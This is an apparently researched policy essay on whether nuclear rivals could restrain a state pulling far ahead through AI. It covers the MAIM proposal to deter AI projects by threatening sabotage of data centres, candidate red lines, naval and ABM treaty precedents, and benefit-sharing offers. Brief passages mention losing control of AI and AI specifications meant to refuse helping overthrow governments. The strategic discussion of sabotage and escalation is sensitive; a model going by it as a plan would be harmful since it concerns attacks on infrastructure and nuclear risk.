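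### What an AI-driven gap would share

Ordinary growth gives rivals no date by which they must act, but an AI leader might give them one by publishing its plans. German officers took their date from Russian railway and army programmes, and NSC-68's drafters took theirs from an intelligence estimate. A rival could take one from the timetable for an American missile shield or the launch deadlines in SpaceX's satellite licence. The date might well be wrong, as American estimates of the first Soviet and Chinese nuclear tests were, but a government can still conclude from a wrong date that it has to act before then.

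A nuclear rival of an AI leader is less likely than Germany was in 1914 to believe that it must fight before it is too late. Moltke believed that Germany could still win a war in 1914 but not in 1917. The rival could not win a war even now, so it has no such reason to hurry. However, its threats might stop working. If it expected that to happen soon, it would have a reason to provoke a crisis early, and its position would begin to resemble Bethmann Hollweg's.

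The leader's intentions would be as hard to judge as Russia's were. In a letter to his ambassador in London on 18 July 1914, Jagow conceded that the Russian government of the day was peace-loving and half friendly to Germany, but he feared what a later government might do with the new army and railways. The ambassador, Prince Lichnowsky, replied that Russia's interests lay in the east and that it had no motive for attacking Germany. Schuker calls this reply unanswerable and adds that German leaders had no intelligence suggesting that Russia would turn hostile. But Lichnowsky couldn't promise what Russia would want in 1920, just as nobody could promise a rival what an AI leader would want after several changes of government.

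Distrust was not enough to cause a war after 1945. American officials thought much worse of Stalin than Jagow did of the Tsar, but they still did not attack, mainly because they came to see that the losses would be too great and that a war would settle too little. They had nine years to work that out, from the first atomic bombs to Eisenhower's 1954 decision against an attack. An economy that doubled every year would grow 512-fold in that time.

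## Threatening sabotage to stop a rival's AI progress

In 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed sabotage and bombing among the ways to stop the Chinese bomb. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang expect governments to treat advanced AI in much the same way. The report describes *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. MAIM is the best-known proposal for what a nuclear rival might do before an AI leader outgrows it.

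### How the threat would work

Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival would fear for its survival if another state alone had superintelligence. That state might develop weapons that nobody else could counter, or it might lose control of the AI, which might then endanger everyone. Because of the commitment problem, the rival could not rely on a promise of restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect the rival to disable the project before it succeeds.

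The rival would begin with covert interference or cyberattacks. If the project continued, the rival could openly attack data centres and eventually threaten targets unrelated to AI. A leader that foresaw this should conclude that a bid for dominance would fail, and accept inspections and limits instead.

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but MAIM is meant to stop a project in advance, while nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. A nuclear rival might find sabotage attractive because it can slow the AI leader even if the leader refuses to stop growing, whereas threatening nuclear war gains the rival nothing unless the leader gives in. Sabotage also starts well below the level of nuclear war.

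*Superintelligence Strategy* separates destabilising AI projects from acceptable ones, and it encourages countries to use AI to compete economically. It singles out the danger of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI. The strategy would allow a leader to use AI only to run its factories.

### The odds of delaying American AI

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025), Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated how likely all this is. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotage, and he splits the argument into three claims, each assuming the previous ones are true.

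| Claim | Delaney's credence |
|---|---|
| China expects to be almost powerless if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney reports as the chance that the dynamic slows American AI by six months or more.

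But as Delaney defines it, the claim about China's attacks already includes the six-month delay. The chance of such a delay is therefore 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent, and the chance that China causes it and the United States then backs down is 25 per cent. That leaves a 17 per cent chance of the most dangerous outcome, in which China has seriously damaged American AI and the United States refuses to yield. Delaney doesn't estimate how likely this outcome is to lead to nuclear war. His list of possible Chinese actions ends with nuclear weapons, but he thinks China is much less likely to take the extreme steps than the mild ones.

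James Fearon argues that even a state with a massive economic lead from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer, which is a reason to doubt that China would, or at least should, expect to become powerless. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. In the same collection, Karl Mueller in effect replies that leaders act on what they believe. A government that feared a disarming strike might attack first even if such a strike was not feasible.

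China would also have to overcome its fear of American retaliation. It might prefer to copy American models and catch up, which would remove the reason to attack. Delaney thinks the United States might back down because its voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and because China, if it were this worried, would probably agree to slow its own AI too. But American hawks might treat any concession as surrender.

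Critics at RAND think the threat is not believable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), points out that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that either would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. He and two colleagues had warned earlier that if both countries adopted the doctrine, each would watch the other with near paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

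The same RAND critics noticed that the threat gives a leader only a weak incentive to stop. If it gives up its AI project to avoid sabotage, it loses the same thing it would lose if the sabotage succeeded, so it might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is still useful because the leader would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would reveal its intentions. The leader could also lose more than the project in later attacks.

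*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts that states will respond to a rival's AI progress, but argues that sabotage would only delay a determined leader. MIRI has long campaigned against building superintelligence. Its analyst David Abecassis reports that in war games he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI and both continued more slowly. A government that thinks the world is at stake will not give up because of a delay. To deter it, the attacker would have to threaten wider damage, which is far more likely to lead to war.

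### A leader that grows 3 per cent a month

MIRI and Delaney both worry that a leader could get around any threat by *salami slicing*, which means advancing in steps that are each too small to justify a response. Delaney's example is a country that keeps adding a little computing capacity.

Economic growth has the same effect even if nobody intends it. Suppose a leader and its rival start with economies of the same size, the rival's economy does not grow, and the leader's grows by 3 per cent a month. That is about 43 per cent a year, which is extremely fast, but each month looks much like the one before. After ten years the leader's economy is about 35 times (1.03¹²⁰) as large as its rival's.

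| Time | Leader's size relative to rival | Rival's share of their combined output | Share the rival loses in the next month | Highest risk of catastrophe worth running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 50% | 0.7 points | 20% |
| 3 years | 2.9 | 26% | 0.6 points | 11% |
| 5 years | 5.9 | 15% | 0.4 points | 7% |
| 7 years | 12 | 8% | 0.2 points | 4% |
| 10 years | 35 | 3% | 0.1 points | 1% |

The last column uses the earlier brinkmanship formula, assuming that the rival wants to save its remaining share, that the leader has a 50% chance of yielding, and that catastrophe is as bad as losing everything in dispute.

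The rival's share never falls by more than three-quarters of a percentage point in a month. It falls fastest at the start, when the two sides are equal and the boom might still end early. Waiting one more month never loses the rival much, and it shows whether the growth will last. But the longer the rival waits, the less it has left to save, and the smaller the risk it can justify. Waiting could be a sensible decision every month for ten years and still leave the rival with 3 per cent.

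These figures count only the loss of output. The risk worth running would jump if the rival also expected to lose its nuclear deterrent.

### Vague threats and early warnings

Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has announced exactly what would get one shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew its aircraft would never be shot down.

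A vague threat could in principle deter growth too. If the leader thought that each month of growth had a 1 per cent chance of provoking a serious attack, the chance over ten years would be about 70 per cent. A government that looked that far ahead might well slow down, but one that considered only the coming month would not. Each month without an attack would also give the leader some evidence that its rival could tolerate its current size.

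The line can be vague, but it can't deter the leader if the leader doesn't know it exists, as with the KGB's score of 40.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that a rival can show what it won't tolerate by escalating gradually. It can start with a minor cyberattack to warn the leader that it has gone too far, which leaves time to negotiate before anything worse happens. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM would lead straight to war, but it is hard to reconcile with another of their arguments. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney objected that governments might not be able to tell who was behind an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this doesn't matter, because sabotage slows a project whoever did it. But the leader can't learn what its rival objects to from a breakdown it can't trace. To send a warning, the rival has to reveal itself and risk retaliation.

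The sabotage would be even harder to interpret if the rival objected to growth in general. The reason for attacking an AI laboratory just after it had automated its research would be fairly obvious. But if the rival shut down a steelworks, the leader might think it was objecting to the steelworks itself, objecting to the army that bought the steel, or responding to an unrelated dispute over Taiwan.

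### Five possible lines

A rival that wanted to make a clearer threat would have to choose a measurable line that the leader must not cross. The table roughly rates five candidates on whether the rival could see the leader cross the line, whether this would happen early enough to matter, and whether the line would still work if the leader advanced in small steps.

| Line | Visibility | Timing | Resistance to small steps |
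|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world output | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Doubling time of the economy | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Computing capacity | Good | Good | Fair |
| Fully automated AI research | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Missile defences in orbit | Good | Good for saving the arsenal, poor for stopping growth | Fair |

Share of world output is the most direct measure of outgrowing a rival, but it records growth that has already happened. The two sides could also argue for years about the number, because it differs so much depending on whether output is compared at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity.

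*Doubling time* gives an earlier warning, because growth speeds up before the leader becomes much larger. But the rival would need many months of reliable statistics to be sure of the change. A leader could also obey the limit and still outgrow everyone. If the rule was that no economy may double in less than a year, a leader that doubled every 13 months would comply and still be 600 times its original size after ten years.

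*Computing capacity* is the best place overall to draw a line. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat, and countries have to build them before they can run the AI that would drive the growth. MIRI recommends drawing lines here, or even earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips. Small increases would still be hard to judge against a line. Estimates put America's computing capacity at seven to nine times China's, so if China had drawn a line at eight, it could not be sure whether the United States had crossed it. Better software can also get more out of the same chips. A ratio that both governments had agreed on would be more robust than a number that one of them announced.

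Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to draw the line at *fully automated AI research*. Its advantage is that it marks a difference in kind, since people either take part in the research or they don't. But AI is taking over research gradually, and a company could keep a few people nominally in charge. Outsiders would also have trouble seeing what the company was doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states will find it harder to watch each other's progress than MAIM assumes.

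Sources disagree about how late this line comes. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. MIRI considers it about the latest point at which anyone could react. A rival worried about growth would have somewhat more time than MIRI suggests, because factories and power stations would take longer to build than software.

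MIRI also points out that a rival can't easily solve the visibility problem by force. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a rival could threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, but it would need those inspections to detect the violation it was threatening to punish.

*Missile defences in orbit* are easy to see, and zero is a natural focal point. Schelling observed that a rule against using any poison gas is much clearer than a rule that allows some. Once the first interceptor is in orbit, the line would have to depend on how many there are, and the United States already plans to put interceptors there. The line also would not restrain growth, since a leader could become 35 times larger without launching any.

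Drawing the line at orbital defences would, however, protect what a nuclear rival needs most. A government that cared mainly about its own survival could draw it there and tolerate almost any amount of growth. One determined not to be outgrown would do better to draw the line at computing capacity, though it would have to accept disputes over whether the leader had crossed it.

### Aiming the threat at growth

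The threat of sabotage is most useful before a boom begins. The most advanced AI depends on a small number of data centres and on supply chains that a powerful state could disrupt, but a boom already under way involves factories, mines and power stations all over the country. In the RAND simulations, resistance likewise usually worked better if it started early.

A little arithmetic shows how much harder growth is to interrupt. If an economy grows by 3 per cent a month and an attack destroys a fraction f of it, the attack sets it back by

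ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(1.03) months

Destroying a tenth of the leader's industry would delay it by 3.6 months. To cause the six-month delay in Delaney's estimate, the rival would have to destroy 16 per cent, or 29 per cent if the economy doubled every year, because a faster-growing economy recovers sooner. Damage on that scale would amount to a major war, probably with nuclear weapons, and no leader would mistake it for sabotage.

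The delay would also be worth much less. Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so a six-month halt in American AI could nearly close that gap if Chinese labs kept working. But if the leader in the example lost six months of growth, it would still be 29 times larger than its rival, instead of 35 times larger, after ten years.

The rival might do better if the leader's robots and factories depended on AI that ran in a few large data centres, because it could then threaten the whole economy by threatening those centres. But the leader would have strong reason to spread its computers out, protect them and build spares, and it could afford to. It would also see an attack on the data centres as an attack on its people's livelihoods, and would be more likely to respond with force.

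Such a threat would be harder to justify than the original one. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. But *Superintelligence Strategy* also accepts economic competition through AI as legitimate. A rival that had accepted such competition when the leader was twice its size would struggle to explain why building the same factories became an act of war once the leader was 35 times its size.

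Several RAND researchers would rather make sabotage pointless. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks, without slowing its progress. Mazarr wants similar protection, along with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly across fields, through "a thousand incremental steps", so that neither country faces a single moment of defeat. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition the same way.

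Mazarr's gradualism makes a panicked attack less likely, but it doesn't help a rival that objects to being outgrown, since the leader in the example also takes small steps. Strong defenses around the leader's AI may also leave its weakest rivals with worse options. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country such as Russia, with little AI of its own, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's AI. For such a country, sabotage is one of the few non-nuclear ways to resist. If the leader's defenses rule out sabotage, the rival can accept its decline or resort to nuclear brinkmanship.

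### American and Chinese talks in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI, so they could have begun to draw a line themselves. After their Washington summit in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for either side to use the channel. Xi had urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026).

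The US and Chinese leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. They also discussed superintelligence without defining it specifically, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its controls on AI chips just before the meeting.

Trump and Xi came closest to setting a limit when they discussed the use of AI in war. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent as saying that it had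 "nothing to do with competition". The country leading in AI could keep this promise while its economy, data centres and research lead grew without limit.

None of the announcements includes a threshold for any of these or indicates what either government would do if the other pulled too far ahead. The White House said in September that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's text, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses "AI". If American officials use "super intelligence" for every chatbot, they could hardly work out where to stop from a Chinese warning not to build superintelligence.

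## Agreed limits on how far a leader may pull ahead

Great powers have agreed before on how far one may pull ahead of another. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States and Japan fixed the relative size of their battle fleets at 5:5:3, so Japan agreed to have a smaller fleet than the other two. The American and Chinese governments set no limit of this kind on each other in 2026.

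### A ratio of battleships

The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed the deal on the conference's opening day. In his speech, printed in Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, he called for a ten-year halt to building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). He started from the navies' existing strength, measured by the tonnage of their capital ships. The three countries would scrap 66 ships, according to The Spectator (1921). Britain and the United States could then have up to 500,000 tons each, and Japan 300,000.

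The ratio made a good focal point because it used small whole numbers and stayed fairly close to the existing fleets. Battleships took years to build and were very hard to hide, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Mikhail Troitskiy argues in *Focal Points in Arms Control* that governments often disagree about which principle should guide a treaty, but once they settle on one, they tend to agree on the numbers fairly easily.

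Each side gave something up. The United States abandoned much of the largest naval building programme in its history. Britain accepted an American battle fleet as large as its own and ended its alliance with Japan. Japan accepted 60 per cent of American strength, though its navy had wanted 70. In return, the Americans and British promised not to strengthen their bases on many Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines.

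Japan accepted the 10:10:6 ratio because it expected the United States and Britain to outbuild it. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) quotes the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, who reasoned that Japan was so much weaker than the other two that it would gain by keeping them "tied down" to that ratio. The treaty gave Japan a better ratio than its shipyards could have maintained in a race. *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, in The National Interest, points out that without stronger American bases nearby, Japan's smaller fleet also dominated the western Pacific. Japan could therefore feel fairly safe at home despite having a weaker navy overall.

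It is less clear that an AI leader would make the same offer. Costlow argues that arms control mostly confirms decisions governments have already made, and Congress did not want to pay for a naval race. Unlike battleships, AI and robot factories would pay for themselves, so a leader would lose far more by agreeing to stop building them.

### Why Japan left

The treaty did not limit how many smaller warships a navy could build, provided they stayed within 10,000 tons and carried guns no larger than 8 inches. The navies soon competed in cruisers, and Japan designed heavy cruisers as substitutes for the battleships it could not build. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, closed most of this loophole. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the London treaty allowed Japan almost 70 per cent of American strength in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60 per cent in heavy cruisers.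 The United States agreed not to finish its last heavy cruisers until 1938, so Japan's ratio in heavy cruisers would reach 72 per cent in 1935 and then decline on a known schedule.

Many Japanese officers saw the ratios as humiliating. On the day Japan accepted 60 per cent, Vice Admiral Katō Kanji shouted that "war with America starts now". In 1930 an assassin shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi six weeks after he won approval for the London treaty, and Katō's faction gradually drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts. Fatton (2017) argues that opposing the limits was rational for the navy, whose duty was to resist a treaty that endangered national security. It is harder to explain why the government let the navy decide.

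In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It wanted a "common upper limit", which would have let it build a fleet as large as any other. The American delegate Norman Davis rejected this in a statement he cabled home (*The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*), arguing that "equal armaments do not insure equal security" because countries differ in geography and in what they have to defend. The two governments now disagreed about whether the limits should be equal, so no ratio could satisfy both.

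Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, doubted that Japan could afford parity, since its army and navy already took about 47 per cent of the national budget. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, Grew (1934) predicted that Japan would compromise once it saw the United States building up to its treaty limits. But Japan walked out of the last conference in January 1936. In September 1941, a Japanese government document quoted by Costlow warned that the American navy would surpass Japan's "after next autumn", and that Japan would eventually have to surrender without a fight. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor three months later. An American oil embargo had given it another reason to hurry, but the end of the ratio had revived the fear that had led Japan to accept it, which was that the United States would outbuild it.

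Computing capacity is the closest modern equivalent of battleship tonnage. If the United States and China also based their limits on existing strength, the ratio would be between 7:1 and 9:1, which China would find much harder to accept than Japan found 5:3. Competition would probably move to more efficient software, as naval competition moved to cruisers. Kreps and colleagues consider traditional arms control a poor fit for AGI, and one of their alternatives is an "AI cartel" that would separate military uses from civilian ones.

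### A limit on missile defence

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty, was much narrower: it limited missile defenses and did not restrict either side's economy. The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to defend their whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could defend two areas with up to 100 interceptors apiece, until a 1974 protocol cut the number of areas to one. The treaty also banned interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

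Each country used its own satellites to check the other, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide anything from them. The treaty also restricted large radars. These take years to build, so a country preparing a forbidden defence would probably reveal itself early. In 1983 American intelligence spotted an unfinished Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the country, although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the borders. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. Satellites had found the radar quickly, but settling the dispute took six years, which would be far too long if one side were growing as fast as an AI leader might.

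The treaty outlasted the Soviet Union by ten years. A fixed limit on interceptors suits a declining state better than a ratio does, because it keeps that state's arsenal effective whatever happens to its economy. A hundred interceptors cannot stop thousands of warheads, whether their owner has half its opponent's economic output or a fifteenth.

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty once it was far ahead. The treaty let either party withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and construction of a test site in Alaska began days after the treaty lapsed in June 2002, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Russia objected but did not threaten war, and the defences that followed have never come close to being able to stop its arsenal.

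Six months' notice would be worth much less in an AI boom. If the leader's industry doubled every month, it would be 64 times as large by the time the treaty lapsed. A safer agreement would limit the factories and radars as well as the interceptors, so the leader would still have years of visible work to do after withdrawing.

### Wealth and power

An AI leader could also try to reassure its rivals by sharing what it gains. *Sharing wealth* means giving them income, goods or AI services. *Sharing power* means giving them a say in the leader's decisions, or the means to resist those decisions.

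Sharing some of its wealth would cost the leader much less than accepting a fixed ratio. Suppose the leader produces 100 times as much as its rival. Giving the rival 1 per cent of its output would double the rival's income and leave the leader with almost 50 times as much. To bring their incomes to 5:3, the ratio the Washington Naval Treaty set for American and Japanese capital ships, the leader would have to give away 37 per cent.

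Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) proposes that countries outside the project that first builds AGI receive mostly wealth. It argues that they should get major benefits and credible assurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty, because otherwise they are more likely to steal AI models or attack. But it expresses reluctance to give authoritarian states much formal power, which would leave China, Russia and North Korea with little.

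Forethought suggests fixed voting shares for the democracies inside the project. If votes depended on population, a country could create huge numbers of digital citizens and take control. A nuclear rival might also want a fixed share, since its vote would not shrink as its share of world output fell.

The table compares the main offers.

| Offer | What the rival gains | How it could check | What would bind a leader far ahead |
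|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to respect sovereignty | Its borders and government | Only by watching what the leader does | Domestic opinion and the leader's reputation |
| Share of output | Income | By counting the payments | Very little |
| Shares in AI companies | Income, perhaps some votes | Through company accounts | The leader's own courts |
| AI models, chips and robots on its own soil | The means to grow | By using them | The difficulty of taking them back |
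| Reserved portion of space | Room to grow later | With telescopes and satellites | Very little until the rival gets there |
| Limits on missile defence | An arsenal that still works | With satellites | The arsenal itself |
| AI that refuses to help overthrow foreign governments | Protection from an AI-run army | By inspecting the leader's AI | The AI systems |

A leader gives up least by promising to respect other nations' sovereignty. Guest (2026) calls such a strategy restraint and outlines ways the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. The strategy would be useful even if adversaries only imagined the threat.

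Payments are easy to verify but just as easy to stop. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* notes that some analysts in leading states want to make access to AI's benefits conditional on adopting common safety standards. A rival that came to depend on such benefits would give the leader a new way to pressure it. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* predicts that benefit sharing, on its present course, will reinforce the concentration of power.

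*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes opening shares in AI companies to investors around the world. These shares would exist under the leader's laws, so although they look more permanent, a nuclear rival would have reason to fear that the leader could freeze them, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022.

Reserving part of space could follow a rule in the Law of the Sea convention. Under that rule, a company that wants to mine the deep seabed must propose an area large enough for two mines, and the international authority keeps half of it for later use. Since the company doesn't know which half it will get, it has a reason to make the halves equally valuable. A rival could see whether the leader had built in the orbits reserved for the rival, but without machines of its own it could neither use those orbits nor evict anyone from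 them. The reservation would be more useful to the rival if the leader supplied some of the machines.

### What could still bind the leader

Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it once it was dominant, because the usual international pressure would no longer work. The end of the ABM Treaty supports his view, since a much smaller lead than the one he has in mind was enough for the United States to withdraw.

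Even if foreigners could not restrain the leading country, its voters might refuse to support the conquest of a harmless rival, and its courts might enforce a treaty. But George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty without a vote in Congress, and *AI takeoff and nuclear war* warns that even democratic leaders may come to think that elections will not decide their future.

AI systems could provide a new restraint of this kind. Delaney suggests that the United States could write into its AI's specifications that the AI must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build a new AI without this rule. If AI did most of the leader's work and fighting, there might be nobody else able to carry out an order to overthrow a foreign government. Unlike the other restraints, this one could become stronger as the leader relied more on AI.

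The rival would find it very hard to confirm that the rule was real. It would have to examine how the developers had trained their AI, look for hidden exceptions, and make sure that no secret laboratory had a version without the rule. The leader would be reluctant to show a rival its best systems, and Delaney thinks it may not want to bind itself at all. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt proposes that an AI that both sides understood could arbitrate and enforce their agreements, but he adds that nobody could trust one enough yet. Even a perfect rule of this kind would protect only the rival's government, so the leader's AI could fill the solar system with factories without breaking it.

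Another reply is that the leader could make early transfers that it could not take back. Nobody can recall an AI model after a rival has copied it, and seizing a chip plant on the rival's soil would mean war. The transfers would have to let the rival keep growing. If the leader doubled its output every year and the rival stood still, even a gift that made the rival half the leader's size would leave it at about 1/2,000 of the leader's size ten years later. But if the leader gave enough to prevent this, it would also give up much of its lead and might strengthen the rival's army.

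A continuing exchange might be easier to sustain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology while the leader shares other discoveries. The pact can hold without outside enforcement because each side does better by keeping to it. But when being ahead is very valuable, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Two countries would therefore have to agree before the leader had pulled too far ahead.

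The last reply is that a vastly richer leader would have little reason to break its word. Delaney points out that in a confrontation with China, the leader could lose trade and divert resources from its own growth, and that any surviving Chinese weapons would put American cities at risk. A leader with 99.9 per cent of the world's output could gain only another 0.1 per cent by taking the rest.

Delaney also distinguishes a lead that guarantees victory from a larger one that makes victory possible with almost no sacrifice. With the larger lead, conquering the rival would take as little sacrifice as leaving it alone, so the rival's safety would depend on what the leader's government wanted. Greed would by then be a weak motive for conquest, but fear might still be a strong one, because a poor rival's warheads would threaten just as many people as before and the leader might have the means to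 remove the danger. A limit on missile defence would require the leader to choose to keep living with that danger.
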